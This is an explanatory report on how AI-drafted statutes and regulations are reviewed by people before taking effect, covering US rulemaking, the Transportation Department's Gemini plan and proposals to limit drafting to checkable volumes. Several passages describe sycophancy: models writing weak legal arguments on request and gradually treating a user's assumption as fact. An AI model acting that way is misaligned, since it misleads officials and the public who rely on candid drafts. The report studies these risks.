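# Human checking of AI-drafted laws and regulations before they take effect

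## How a rule comes into force, and where AI drafting enters

Legislators, government agencies and city councils have begun to draft rules with language models, which are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that produce text in response to a written request. In this report, "rules" are binding public texts, including a legislature's statutes, an agency's regulations and a city's ordinances. Officials who draft with a model usually promise review, which means that a person with the power to change or stop the draft will examine it before it takes effect. The value of that promise depends a good deal on the process the draft enters, because very different people read different kinds of rules. Most of the documented cases are American, and US federal regulations pass through an unusually long series of checks.

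### The path of a federal regulation

A US agency gets its authority to regulate from Congress, through a statute that orders or allows it to regulate some activity. A regulation that the agency validly issues binds people and courts as fully as the statute does, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains.

Agency staff write a proposed rule, and their colleagues review it before it leaves the agency. Subject specialists check the facts, economists check the costs, and lawyers check whether the statute permits the rule. *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a ten-step list from the federal firearms bureau (ATF), includes an internal approval before each of the two times the rule goes to the White House. These colleagues are best placed to catch a wrong figure or a misread study because they have the underlying files.

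The document has a non-binding preamble followed by binding regulatory text, which amends the Code of Federal Regulations, the standing collection of federal regulations. In the preamble, the agency describes the problem, cites its data, explains its choices and names its legal authority, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). The official standard, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Preamble requirements*, is that a preamble must make the rule's basis and purpose clear to a reader "who is not an expert in the subject area". The explanation matters because US agencies must base a rule on the evidence, explain it and answer significant comments, a duty known as reasoned decision-making. A court looks for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and the decision, according to Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute,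 a trade-union body, in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). A serious enough error in the preamble can therefore lead a court to strike down the regulatory text, even if that text contains no errors.

If the rule is "significant" because of its economic effects or the policy issues it raises, the draft next goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA's analysts check that it is consistent with the President's policies and assess the quality of its cost-benefit analysis. They also send it to other agencies, whose staff may notice conflicts with their own programmes. OIRA usually has up to 90 days, with one possible extension of up to 30. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Speeding Up Deregulation* (2025), OIRA cut this limit in October 2025 to 28 days for most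 deregulatory actions, and to 14 where the regulation at issue is "facially unlawful".

OIRA reviews only a minority of rules. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* counts 450 reviews in 2025, including reviews of proposed rules. Federal agencies usually issue more than 3,000 final rules a year, according to an older estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2013). A presidential order of February 2025 has since extended OIRA review to the historically independent agencies (Office of Management and Budget, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, 2025). Still, for most rules, nobody in government outside the agency has to read the substance before it is published.

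The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment. Agencies generally allow 30 to 60 days for comments, though Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order that governs OIRA review, recommends at least 60 (Harvard EELP, *Regulatory Process Summary*, 2025). An agency may not decide by counting comments for and against. It needs information from the public that its own staff lack, such as a cost nobody estimated or a group of people who could not comply. In practice, this check may be weaker than it looks. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog describes agencies that largely settle a rule before comments open, and commenters who write mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit.

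After the comment period, staff revise the text and answer the major criticisms in the preamble. They cannot add a provision that the proposal gave no warning of, and a large change requires a new proposal. The final rule goes back through internal approval and, if it is significant, through OIRA. The agency then publishes it with an effective date, when it becomes binding. This is normally at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for major rules, to give Congress time to consider voiding them. Courts review a rule only if somebody sues. A judge may strike down a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the statute, violates the Constitution or skipped a required procedure, but judges rule on the objections the parties raise and do not check the rest of the text for errors.

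Several exceptions shorten this process, so fewer people read the rule before it takes effect or they have less time to read it. An agency with "good cause" may skip the proposal and the public comments. It may also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication, and take comments afterwards. The 30-day wait does not apply to a rule that relieves a restriction. *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that OIRA's acting head, in the memo that shortened the review periods, also encouraged agencies to invoke good cause when they repeal regulations they now consider unlawful. In principle, some repeals could therefore go from draft to law with 14 days at OIRA, no public comment and no waiting period, unless a court ruled the shortcut illegal. Courts have generally read the good-cause exception narrowly.

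Agencies can use AI at almost every step. Its best-documented use is sorting comments, which contractors once did by photocopying letters and clipping them into categories, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled at a panel covered by Government Executive. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already analyses comments with a generative tool, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The advocacy group Public Citizen, a critic of AI drafting, describes SweetREX, a government tool that was still in development in August 2025. It was planned to pick regulations to cut, write the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. An agency that used a model this way would also have it write the preamble, which gives the agency's reasons for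 the rule.

### Statutes and ordinances

A statute gets different readers. Where a legislature has a professional drafting office, a minister or member supplies the policy and trained drafters turn it into text, checking the definitions, the cross-references and the fit with existing law. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office does this work for the whole country. Committee members, who are the most likely to hear from people the bill would hurt, then hear witnesses and amend it. The full chamber votes, and in most American states a second chamber and a governor follow. Legislatures generally have nothing like the duty of reasoned decision-making, so they may pass a bill without explaining their evidence to anyone.

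Staffing varies enormously. South Dakota has roughly 60 people to help its lawmakers with research and drafting, the smallest legislative staff in the United States, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). One of those lawmakers, Kent Roe, is also a full-time farmland appraiser. He uses a chatbot to improve his proposals and regards it as an extension of an old habit: legislators have long copied bill language from other states or from interest groups, as News From The States reports. Nor do human drafters and committees catch everything. In Estonia a member of the public built an AI error-finder that flagged a flaw in gambling-tax legislation, one that was costing the state some €2 million a month, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

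A city ordinance may have one drafter and one vote. In a large city, a municipal lawyer often drafts the text and council committees hold hearings, but in a small one, a council member can write it alone and colleagues can pass it the same evening. The council members are then the only check, and some of them will have read only the title. In 2023, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to write what Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?* calls the first entirely AI-drafted bill.

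### What a language model does when asked for a draft

A model starts from the request and any documents the user attaches. It uses patterns from its training text to calculate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the draft is complete. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early period, describes such models as extremely large text predictors and warns against treating them as encyclopedias. Published regulations and public comments are plentiful online, so a model's draft has numbered sections, defined terms and the right official tone.

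None of that depends on whether the content is true. The essay recounts that when Professor Steve Balla asked ChatGPT for his biography, it got his field right but placed him at the wrong Washington university and credited him with a book he had not written. All of it was plausible for a man in his position, and plausible text is roughly what a text predictor is designed to produce.

Models have improved greatly since then. Many can now search the web or a legal database and look up a statute before citing it, which prevents many inventions of this kind. As recently as 2025, Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still rated language models below expert human drafters, though that judgement may already be out of date. However skilled the model, its draft can draw only on the training text, the request and any documents the model has. If nobody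 supplied the agency's inspection records, or a court order that applies to a single county, the draft will read just as smoothly without them. Clumsy prose often shows a reviewer where a human drafter was unsure, a cue that is usually missing from a model's even prose.

### Two kinds of checking, two kinds of error

Verification is checking that a draft is accurate, meaning that its sources exist, its cross-references work and it fits existing law. A lawyer verifies a draft by looking up each section of the United States Code that it cites and confirming that the section grants the power the agency is using. Validation is checking that a rule, if people followed it, would do what its makers intend, which even an accurate draft may fail to do. Engineers validate a new arsenic limit for drinking water when they ask whether it would reduce the arsenic people swallow or push households onto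 untested private wells.

An error of commission is a mistake visible in the draft, such as a fine of $10,000 when the statute allows no more than $1,000. An error of omission is the absence of something the draft should contain, such as an exception for guide dogs in a ban on animals in restaurants. A reviewer can find the wrong fine by comparing the draft with the statute, but someone has to think of guide dogs to notice the missing exception, because nothing in the draft points to it.

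Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. For example, an agency lawyer might notice an unfamiliar case name in a draft but leave it in because the software's last twenty citations were correct.

### How common AI drafting is

Nobody has a count of AI-drafted rules. The most quoted figure, from the polling firm Gallup, measures something much broader: how many US public-sector employees use AI at work. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports that 43% used it at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 28% in mid-2024, and that 21% used it daily or several times a week. The 43% would include someone who only used a chatbot to edit a few emails. Closer to lawmaking, the share of US state legislative staff who use AI in legislative work rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, while most states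 had no official policy on it, according to Pluribus News (2025). The change looks steeper among national parliaments. Bar-Siman-Tov cites a 2024 survey in which 29% used AI for any purpose and only 3% used it for drafting bills and managing amendments, though 27% planned to use it in lawmaking. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* gives a preliminary 2026 figure of 88%, but this covers every use, including transcription.

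Such surveys probably miss some of the drafting. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) describes parliamentary staff and members who work with their own unsanctioned tools. The gap is wider in the US executive branch. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies are using AI to write regulations without acknowledging it in specific rulemakings, and that readers may not be able to detect it. If she is right, someone reading a new federal regulation in late 2026 cannot reliably tell whether a model drafted it.

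### Three views and five disputes

One view is that a model should draft quickly and people should correct its mistakes. The best-known example is the US Transportation Department's plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* accuses the department's leaders of welcoming the risks for the sake of speed. Another view accepts machine drafting but would limit it to what people can properly check. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) illustrates the concern behind this view by describing an administration that is cutting its workforce while taking on more regulatory work. A third view is that officials must write the reasons for a rule themselves, however good the machine's version is. Dooling comes close to this view, since she accepts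 that AI can legitimately help but calls policy decisions "human terrain".

The disagreement turns on five questions:

- Do reviewers actually catch the errors in a machine's draft, omissions included?
- Can review keep up once drafts cost almost nothing to produce?
- How much can anyone check before the effective date, given that some faults appear only when people try to comply?
- If a fault does get through, is harm to those people an acceptable way of finding it?
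- Who answers for a rule when the official who signed it did not write it, and perhaps did not read all of it?

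## The case for fast machine drafting with human correction

A US agency can take months or years to write a complex regulation, and the people the rule would help have to wait. A language model can produce a draft in minutes. Supporters of fast drafting argue that if staff then correct the model's mistakes, the public gets the rule sooner and loses little in quality, because human drafts contain mistakes too. The best-documented attempt at this is at the US Department of Transportation, whose regulations cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals.

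### The Transportation Department's plan

ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. In December 2025, more than 100 employees, including division heads, senior lawyers and rule writers, had watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. Daniel Cohen, whom Global Government Forum's *US transport department ‘to use AI to draft regulations’* identifies as assistant general counsel for regulation, had told colleagues they would see tools to "help us do our job better and faster".

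One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. But one staff member noticed that it seemed to lack the binding text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. Three people said the presenter showed little concern about invented content, since staff would be there to catch it. One employee concluded that the job would now be to "proofread this machine product".

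Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, set out the aims at a leadership meeting in January. According to notes that ProPublica reviewed, he said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. The department could then go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House's regulatory reviewers at OIRA, in 30 days. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said. "We want good enough." He also said "We're flooding the zone", which suggests that the department wanted more rules as well as faster ones.

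The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule, according to a staff member briefed on it. Zerzan called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Two administration technology officials were sceptical that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one attributed the claim to marketing. Cohen, Zerzan and the department's press office did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

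The 80% to 90% figure deserves little weight. It comes from one person's memory of an enthusiastic presentation, and no published measurement supports it. It is also unclear what it is a percentage of. A preamble is often much longer than the regulatory text it introduces, so a model could write 90% of the words and leave out everything legally binding. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad", but a court can strike down a rule because of a flaw in its preamble. The demonstration showed how easily a document can look finished without its most important part. It is weaker evidence of what Gemini can do, because a better request might have produced the missing text and models have improved since.

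### What the department has published since

In later documents, the department promises more care than Zerzan did. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which governs how the department makes regulations, took effect in May. Its preamble says the department "produces its best work" when it has strong public input, the best available data, and sound law and economics. The department accepts some delay in exchange for better rules, though it expects the delay to be minimal. Rules that would cost the economy $100 million or more a year must go through an extra round of public comment.

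These procedures are hard to reconcile with "good enough", but they don't show that the department changed its mind. It proposed them in May 2025, months before the Gemini demonstration, and they largely restore ones that the previous administration had repealed. The 30-day plan is also still possible, because the extra comment round can come after the first proposal. The $100 million test is based on what a rule costs the economy, so a repeal that saved companies money would probably not trigger it, even if the repealed rule had protected people.

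The most specific promise of a human check came later, in a U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) AI policy dated 26 August. It requires that when staff use AI for a "final DOT action document", the results be "reviewed and validated by a qualified and responsible employee". The policy also ties the amount of oversight to how often staff use a tool and how much is at stake. It calls for human oversight in general but does not define a final action document, so the validation requirement presumably covers a final rule but may not cover a proposed one. It also does not specify what the employee must check or how long the employee should have to do it. The posted copy carries the Secretary's signature, but its effective date is still a placeholder, "JULY XX, 2026".

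The policy could also make the reviewer's job harder. The department will delete prompts and AI outputs after seven days, unless staff move them into its official records. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends giving reviewers the prompts so they can see whether someone steered the model towards a conclusion. On a 30-day schedule, the prompts could already be gone if a lawyer first opened the draft in the third week.

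It is harder to tell how much drafting the department now does this way. The Volpe Center's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence at U.S. Department of Transportation* (2026) describes a staff chatbot that reached more than 5,000 users and new tests of agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with less supervision, but it does not mention rule drafting. The department already uses agentic AI to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, according to the Bloomberg report that the Society of Environmental Journalists excerpted. The department must also list its AI uses publicly. It updated that list, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), in October, but its stated coverage ends on 15 November 2025, before the Gemini demonstration.

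### Other adopters

The most ambitious programme is in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025, Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest regular updates to the country's laws and to issue legislation up to 70% faster. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* predicts that people will still propose, debate and vote on the laws. That political check depends on who those people are. The UAE is a federation of monarchies whose legislators are not directly elected, so citizens who spotted a bad law would have little power over the people who passed it.

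In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered every state agency to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year. According to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws*, the aim was to cut the state's regulation by a third. The software scans existing rules for places to trim and can propose new text. Vulcan promises to support that text with citations, which at least give a reviewer something to look up, but McQue does not mention any rule about who must check them. Vulcan's chief executive has called other parts of the article inaccurate, denying that the company works with the US Department of Education or a South Carolina deregulation group, but did not dispute the account of Virginia.

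FiscalNote, a legislative software company, offers a tool called PolicyNote that tracks bills, helps draft them and predicts whether they will pass. The company says it has customers in all three branches of the federal government and in dozens of other public bodies, but has not named them. Neither McQue nor NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) describes any human review that comes with the product. Checking a draft is left to the office that asked for it, which could be a legislature with its own lawyers or one member working alone.

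### The arguments for speed

If a safety rule would prevent 12 deaths a year, each month of delay means one more death on average. The department already puts a money value on lives saved when it weighs a rule's costs and benefits, so it could price delay the same way. Some commenters on its April regulation objected that the added procedures would delay safety rules. Companies also lose from delay. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its AI strategy, says "AI-assisted rulemaking" will help give innovators "a faster and clearer path to market".

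The proportion of time a model saves depends on how long the other stages take. Schneier on Security argues that drafting is rarely what holds up a new law, because people spend much longer amending it, bargaining and reaching agreement. Federal regulations also go through fixed stages after drafting. For a significant rule, two OIRA reviews of up to 90 days each, 60 days of comments and a 30-day wait before the rule takes effect add up to nine months. If a model cut drafting from six months to one, the total would fall from 15 months to 10, leaving aside the time staff need to revise the rule after comments. For a deregulatory rule, two 28-day reviews and 30 days of comments take about three months, so the same cut would reduce the total from nine months to four, a larger proportional saving because the other checks are shorter.

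Supporters also point out that human drafters make mistakes, some of them serious. In 2015, a four-word slip in the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, nearly brought down a programme that covered more than 7 million people (Sanders and Schneier, 2025, *AI Will Write Complex Laws*). Software is good at finding such errors. If an insurance bill repeats a list of disasters but leaves one out on a single page, a model can flag the gap that a tired lawyer might miss. Coglianese, the regulation scholar, told NPR that people have "their own frailties, biases, limitations" and that AI could reduce both mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking.

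Coglianese's comparison also covers who drafts laws now. Legislators often leave the writing to their staff, and some adopt a lobbyist's bill with few changes. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI "might be an improvement on some of them". If a legislator may sign an intern's or a lobbyist's text after reading it, it is hard to see why AI-drafted text should be forbidden. AI might even reduce lobbyists' influence. Sanders and Schneier cite research showing that the state legislatures with the fewest resources copy the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills, and a chatbot gives their members another source of cheap help.

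A machine draft may not be neutral, since lobbyists can use the same tools. Schneier on Security warns that AI could mass-produce what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", loopholes so small that readers may not notice them until they take effect. A legislator who receives a bill from an oil company also knows whose interests to look for, but has no such clue when reading a chatbot's draft, even if the request that produced it was slanted.

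Sanders and Schneier argue that AI drafting could shift power from the executive branch to Congress. When Congress passes a vague statute, the executive decides the details. Legislators who distrust the president would rather decide them themselves. In one study of US laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, significant laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar laws passed when one party controlled both branches. The Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write detailed laws in 2024, when it overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill gaps in statutes. But legislatures often lack the expertise and labour that detailed laws require. A model can draft text on crop machinery and street lighting in the same afternoon, so Congress could write more of the details itself.

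Sanders and Schneier concede that Congress also has good political reasons to stay vague, since vagueness leaves the unpopular choices to someone else. More fundamentally, legislators gain control over the details of a law only if they know what those details are. Sanders and Schneier write that no one person can understand how every provision of today's longest bills would work, and they suggest that AI could explain the bills to members. That might help, but members who relied on a model both to write a provision and to explain it would have handed over much of the decision they were trying to take back from the executive.

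### From "humans err" to "review makes it safe"

Sanders and Schneier call the risks of AI-written law "not dramatically different from what we endure today". This supports fast drafting only if machine drafts that people have reviewed are no worse than today's laws and regulations. Those are usually human drafts that other people have reviewed, so showing that human first drafts are flawed is not enough.

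The number of errors that reach the public is the number in the draft multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. Suppose a human draft has ten serious errors and reviewers catch six, leaving four. If a model's draft has only six errors but reviewers catch just two, four still remain. If the agency then issues twice as many rules, the public faces eight errors instead of four.

So the step depends first on the number and type of serious errors in each kind of draft. Coglianese suggested a useful test to McQue, in which trained people and models would look for errors and inconsistencies in the same draft legislation and their results would be compared. This would measure their skill as checkers, and a similar trial could compare them as drafters. The U.S. Department of Transportation policy directs the department's chief AI officer to monitor the accuracy of its models, but does not require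 a comparison with human rule writers. Without one, nobody can say whether the department's machine drafts start out better or worse than the drafts they replace.

The case for fast drafting also depends on whether reviewers catch as large a share of a model's errors as of a person's. Calo is not very worried about this, because senior staff and then the members themselves vet an intern's draft. Coglianese worries that the speed and polish of a model's answers may tempt policymakers to trust them. The four-word slip in the Affordable Care Act is an awkward example for supporters. It shows that human drafters err, but it also got past committees, both chambers of Congress and the president, and fast drafting relies on reviewers like these to catch errors.

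*Some First Principles* accepts that the problem is old, since senior officials have always delegated work to fallible subordinates. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a manager can learn which subordinate is careless with figures and ask that person why a paragraph is there. Different subordinates also make different mistakes, but if every rule writer in a department uses the same model, one weakness in it could cause errors in dozens of rules.

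The Transportation Department also has fewer people left to review drafts. It employed about 57,000 people in January 2025 and almost 4,000 fewer about a year later, including over 100 fewer lawyers, according to federal data cited by ProPublica. The people who leave take with them knowledge of what a draft should contain, which reviewers need to spot omissions, though supporters could reply that a smaller staff needs the help more. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, Skerry argues that checking the evidence a model has assembled for a rule, and looking for what it missed, would probably take longer than having experts assemble it themselves. Skerry gives no timings, and Public Citizen opposes any use of AI by agencies in rulemaking. The claim is plausible for a rule that rests on hundreds of studies, but much less so for a two-page correction to a form.

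Finally, the value of fast drafting depends on how an agency uses the time it saves. If a model saves a rule writer three weeks and the writer spends two of them checking the draft against the agency's files, the rule could be better than before and still be finished sooner. Zerzan's remarks suggest using the time to produce more rules instead. An agency could also keep its human drafters and use the model to look for slips like the one in the Affordable Care Act, which would provide much of the benefit that supporters describe without relying on people to correct a machine's draft.

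## The case for drafting no more than people can check

Under the Transportation Department's plan, the amount of text reviewers face would depend on how fast a model drafts and on a 30-day deadline. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues instead that people's capacity to oversee a model should be a "rate-limiting factor" on how much an agency uses it. If an office's lawyers can properly check 50 pages a week, the office should ask the model for about that many, even if the model could produce 50,000.

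Ascher opposes the department's plan but accepts a good deal of machine drafting. The essay compares a model to a junior employee, such as a law clerk, who can read the literature on a problem, set out competing views, look for weaknesses in a proposal and improve the prose. A manager would welcome this work but check it before relying on it. Ascher thinks a model needs particularly close supervision because it makes factual mistakes and lacks a clerk's judgement, grasp of context and professional accountability. It also tends to do what it is asked. If an official asks for an argument that a statute permits a repeal, the model will probably write one even if the argument is weak, whereas a good clerk might warn that it fails.

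People should check a model's work more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm. When the work directly shapes the substance of a regulation, Ascher suggests that senior staff review it as well. Background research needs checking too, and Ascher warns that staff are especially likely to skip checks on work for internal use. Suppose a model's summary leaves out the one study that found a type of valve unsafe. Engineers could then write a whole standard without knowing about the danger, and a senior reviewer would see nothing wrong with the draft.

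### Which work people can check

Ascher's strictest principle is that agencies should not use a model where checking its output would take about as much effort as doing the work, or more. For example, if a model concludes that a rule is consistent with one court decision, an agency lawyer can check this by reading the decision. But if the model concludes that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent, the lawyer can't check this just by reading the cases it cited, because it may have missed one. To find a missed case, the lawyer would have to search the case law from the beginning, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

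Other jobs are far easier to check than to do. A person might need days to find every reference to a repealed section in a long code, but only a minute to confirm each one that a model finds. This favours using a model as a critic of human drafts. According to *Cabinet Office* (Thomas-Symonds, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, UK government officials who draft legislation with AI most commonly use it to "check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts". Drafters can look up each fault the model reports, but they cannot so easily check that it has missed none, which is the precedent problem again.

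Ascher leaves undecided whether agencies should use AI to summarise public comments, which is a common use. A big proposal can attract thousands of significant comments, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency fails to answer them. To be sure a summary is complete, staff may have to read all the comments. Ascher suggests testing the tool instead. An agency could run it on the comments from an old rulemaking and compare the result with its staff's own analysis, or see whether it picks up a sample of new comments that staff already consider significant. The second test probably gives better evidence, because agencies publish their responses to old comments, and those responses may have been in the model's training text.

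### A test for each task

The following test is this report's own formulation. It combines Ascher's principle about checking effort with the advice to weigh the cost of a mistake. Machine drafting pays only if

D + C + E < H

where:

- D is the time staff spend getting a draft from the model.
- C is the time they spend checking and correcting it.
- E is the expected cost of the errors they miss, meaning the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do.
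- H is the time needed to do the work by hand, including the usual review.

People miss errors in human-written drafts too, so E should count only the additional risk from the machine draft. All four quantities must be in the same unit, here staff hours valued at $100 each. All the numbers below are invented.

In a routine correction, an agency that has moved offices might need to change its address in 12 regulations. Doing this by hand takes six hours. With a model, producing the amendments takes half an hour, and comparing them with the current regulations and searching for any addresses the model missed takes another hour and a half. Using the model also raises the chance that a wrong address gets through by 5 percentage points. Correcting that error would take ten hours, so the added risk amounts to half an hour on average. The total is 2.5 hours, which saves the agency 3.5 hours.

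A safety standard for how often companies must inspect a type of gas pipeline might take 2,000 hours to write by hand. A model's draft might take 20 hours to produce and 1,200 to check, because engineers must search the accident reports and test data for hazards that the draft leaves out. This would save the agency 780 hours, before counting the risk of missed errors. If the machine draft adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a missed error that leads to a $200 million explosion, the expected cost is $200,000, or 2,000 hours at $100 an hour. That raises the total to 3,220 hours, so the agency should write the standard by hand.

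That answer depends heavily on the 1-in-1,000 figure. If the additional risk were below about 1 in 2,600, the machine draft would be worth using, and nobody can estimate the risk of a drafting error that finely. If machine drafts were safer than human ones, E would be negative and the case for using the model would be strong. The test is more useful for small tasks than for whole rules. For example, the same agency could write the inspection intervals by hand and let a model draft the table of contents.

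### Making a draft easier to check

Ascher recommends three safeguards, each aimed at a known weakness of language models. One is to ask the same question several times, perhaps in slightly different words, because a model's answers can vary by chance. If a model finds authority for a fine in only three of five answers, the lawyer knows to read that part of the statute closely. Ascher adds that agreement should increase confidence only modestly. A model that was never given a recent amendment may produce the same wrong answer five times.

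Staff should also ask the model for substantial objections to a position before it reaches a conclusion, and tell it to flag uncertain or disputed claims. These requests are meant to counter sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. An agency can put them in a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Ascher reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, under a system prompt that told it to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. This was a lawyer's informal observation, and newer models have since overtaken Sonnet 4.6. A list of objections can still help reviewers find omissions, because it may mention a group or hazard that the draft ignores.

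The remaining safeguard, showing reviewers the prompts, also helps when nobody meant to steer the model. Ascher describes how a model can gradually start treating a user's assumption as fact during a long conversation. An official might remark early on that small operators face no real risk, and 20 messages later the draft exempts them. The reviewer would need the whole conversation to see why, since the last prompt might be only "now write section 4".

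A court case about humanities grants shows how much a prompt can reveal. Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) recounts how two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to be inclusive and a documentary about a massacre that affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted its answers wholesale and cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026, a federal court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional, relying partly on the wording of the prompt. Someone who saw only the list of cancelled grants would have had much less evidence.

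### Objections and replies

The limit is hard to enforce because offices do not usually measure how many pages their staff can check, so a manager can always claim to have capacity left. Ascher concedes that review could become a formality, and that automation bias may affect even reviewers who have enough time. Ascher also offers the essay's principles as good practice and does not suggest that courts could enforce them.

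Existing law might help keep agencies from drafting more than people can check. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis argue that a US agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the results and why it considers them reliable. Courts already require similar explanations when agencies rely on mathematical models. Ascher and Lewis also argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a machine's proposal has failed in its duty to deliberate. Ascher's article for Tech Policy Press calls such arguments reasonable but untested. They would also be hard to use against an agency that had not disclosed its use of AI.

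Another objection is that officials under deadline will underestimate how long checking takes. DOGE's plans are good evidence of this. According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations and promised to save "93% of Man Hours". The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each deregulatory proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments. It is unclear what became of the plan. DOGE's former general counsel has since written that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI.

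The test above has the same weakness. An official who wants to use the model can pass the test by entering a low figure for C. A shorter check also increases E, but the increase may not appear for years. The best remedy is probably to measure checking time before relying on a figure for it. Staff could check several machine drafts and write several similar ones by hand, while someone with no stake in the deadline recorded the hours. The results might rule out a lot of machine drafting. Ascher wrote in Tech Policy Press that a proper check could well need as much human oversight and judgement as an ordinary rulemaking.

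Supporters of fast drafting can also object that slow review has costs. In the pipeline example, saving 780 hours brings the standard forward by about a month if five people share the work. Suppose the standard would prevent one $200 million explosion every 20 years. A month's delay then costs about $830,000 on average, more than four times the expected cost of the missed error, so the machine draft comes out ahead when the test includes delay.

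This is a serious problem for anyone who treats hand drafting as the safe default. It does not justify a shorter check, because the machine draft in the example still gets 1,200 hours of checking. The agency could gain roughly the same month by putting eight people on the hand draft instead of five, if it had them and they could divide the work. Such people are not very expensive by government standards. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) requests $18.4 million for the 2026 fiscal year to run the office that drafts bills for the US House of Representatives. When a rule repeals a protection, a delay may also cost companies money but keep the public safer.

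### Official guidance

Several parliaments and governments have adopted parts of this view, though they are generally clearer about requiring review than about limiting how much text reviewers receive. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines in December 2024. One of them, *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, advises parliaments to be "extremely cautious" about putting AI into core legislative systems. It calls for experts to validate AI outputs and for rules on disclosing AI use in lawmaking. It also recommends starting with experiments on tasks such as summarising texts, where a failure would not endanger parliaments' main work.

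The IPU's guidelines are less strict than Ascher about volume. The IPU accepts that having a person approve every decision is not always feasible when a system processes a lot of data, and describes an alternative in which people help to develop the system and then monitor it in operation. Ascher would instead use the model less. However, the IPU's advice covers all parliamentary AI, and monitoring is easier to defend for a search tool than for the text of a law.

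A review requirement can conflict with a project's other goals. The Senate of Italy's *Drafting of amendments to legislative texts* (2024), which the IPU published as an example for other parliaments, describes a plan for an amendment-drafting tool. A staff member enters the original text and the desired change, the model drafts the amendment, and a drafting committee reviews it for legal and procedural compliance. The plan would measure success partly by accuracy and partly by the percentage of amendments that need "minimal human intervention". A committee that corrected more drafts would therefore make the tool look worse, even if every correction was right.

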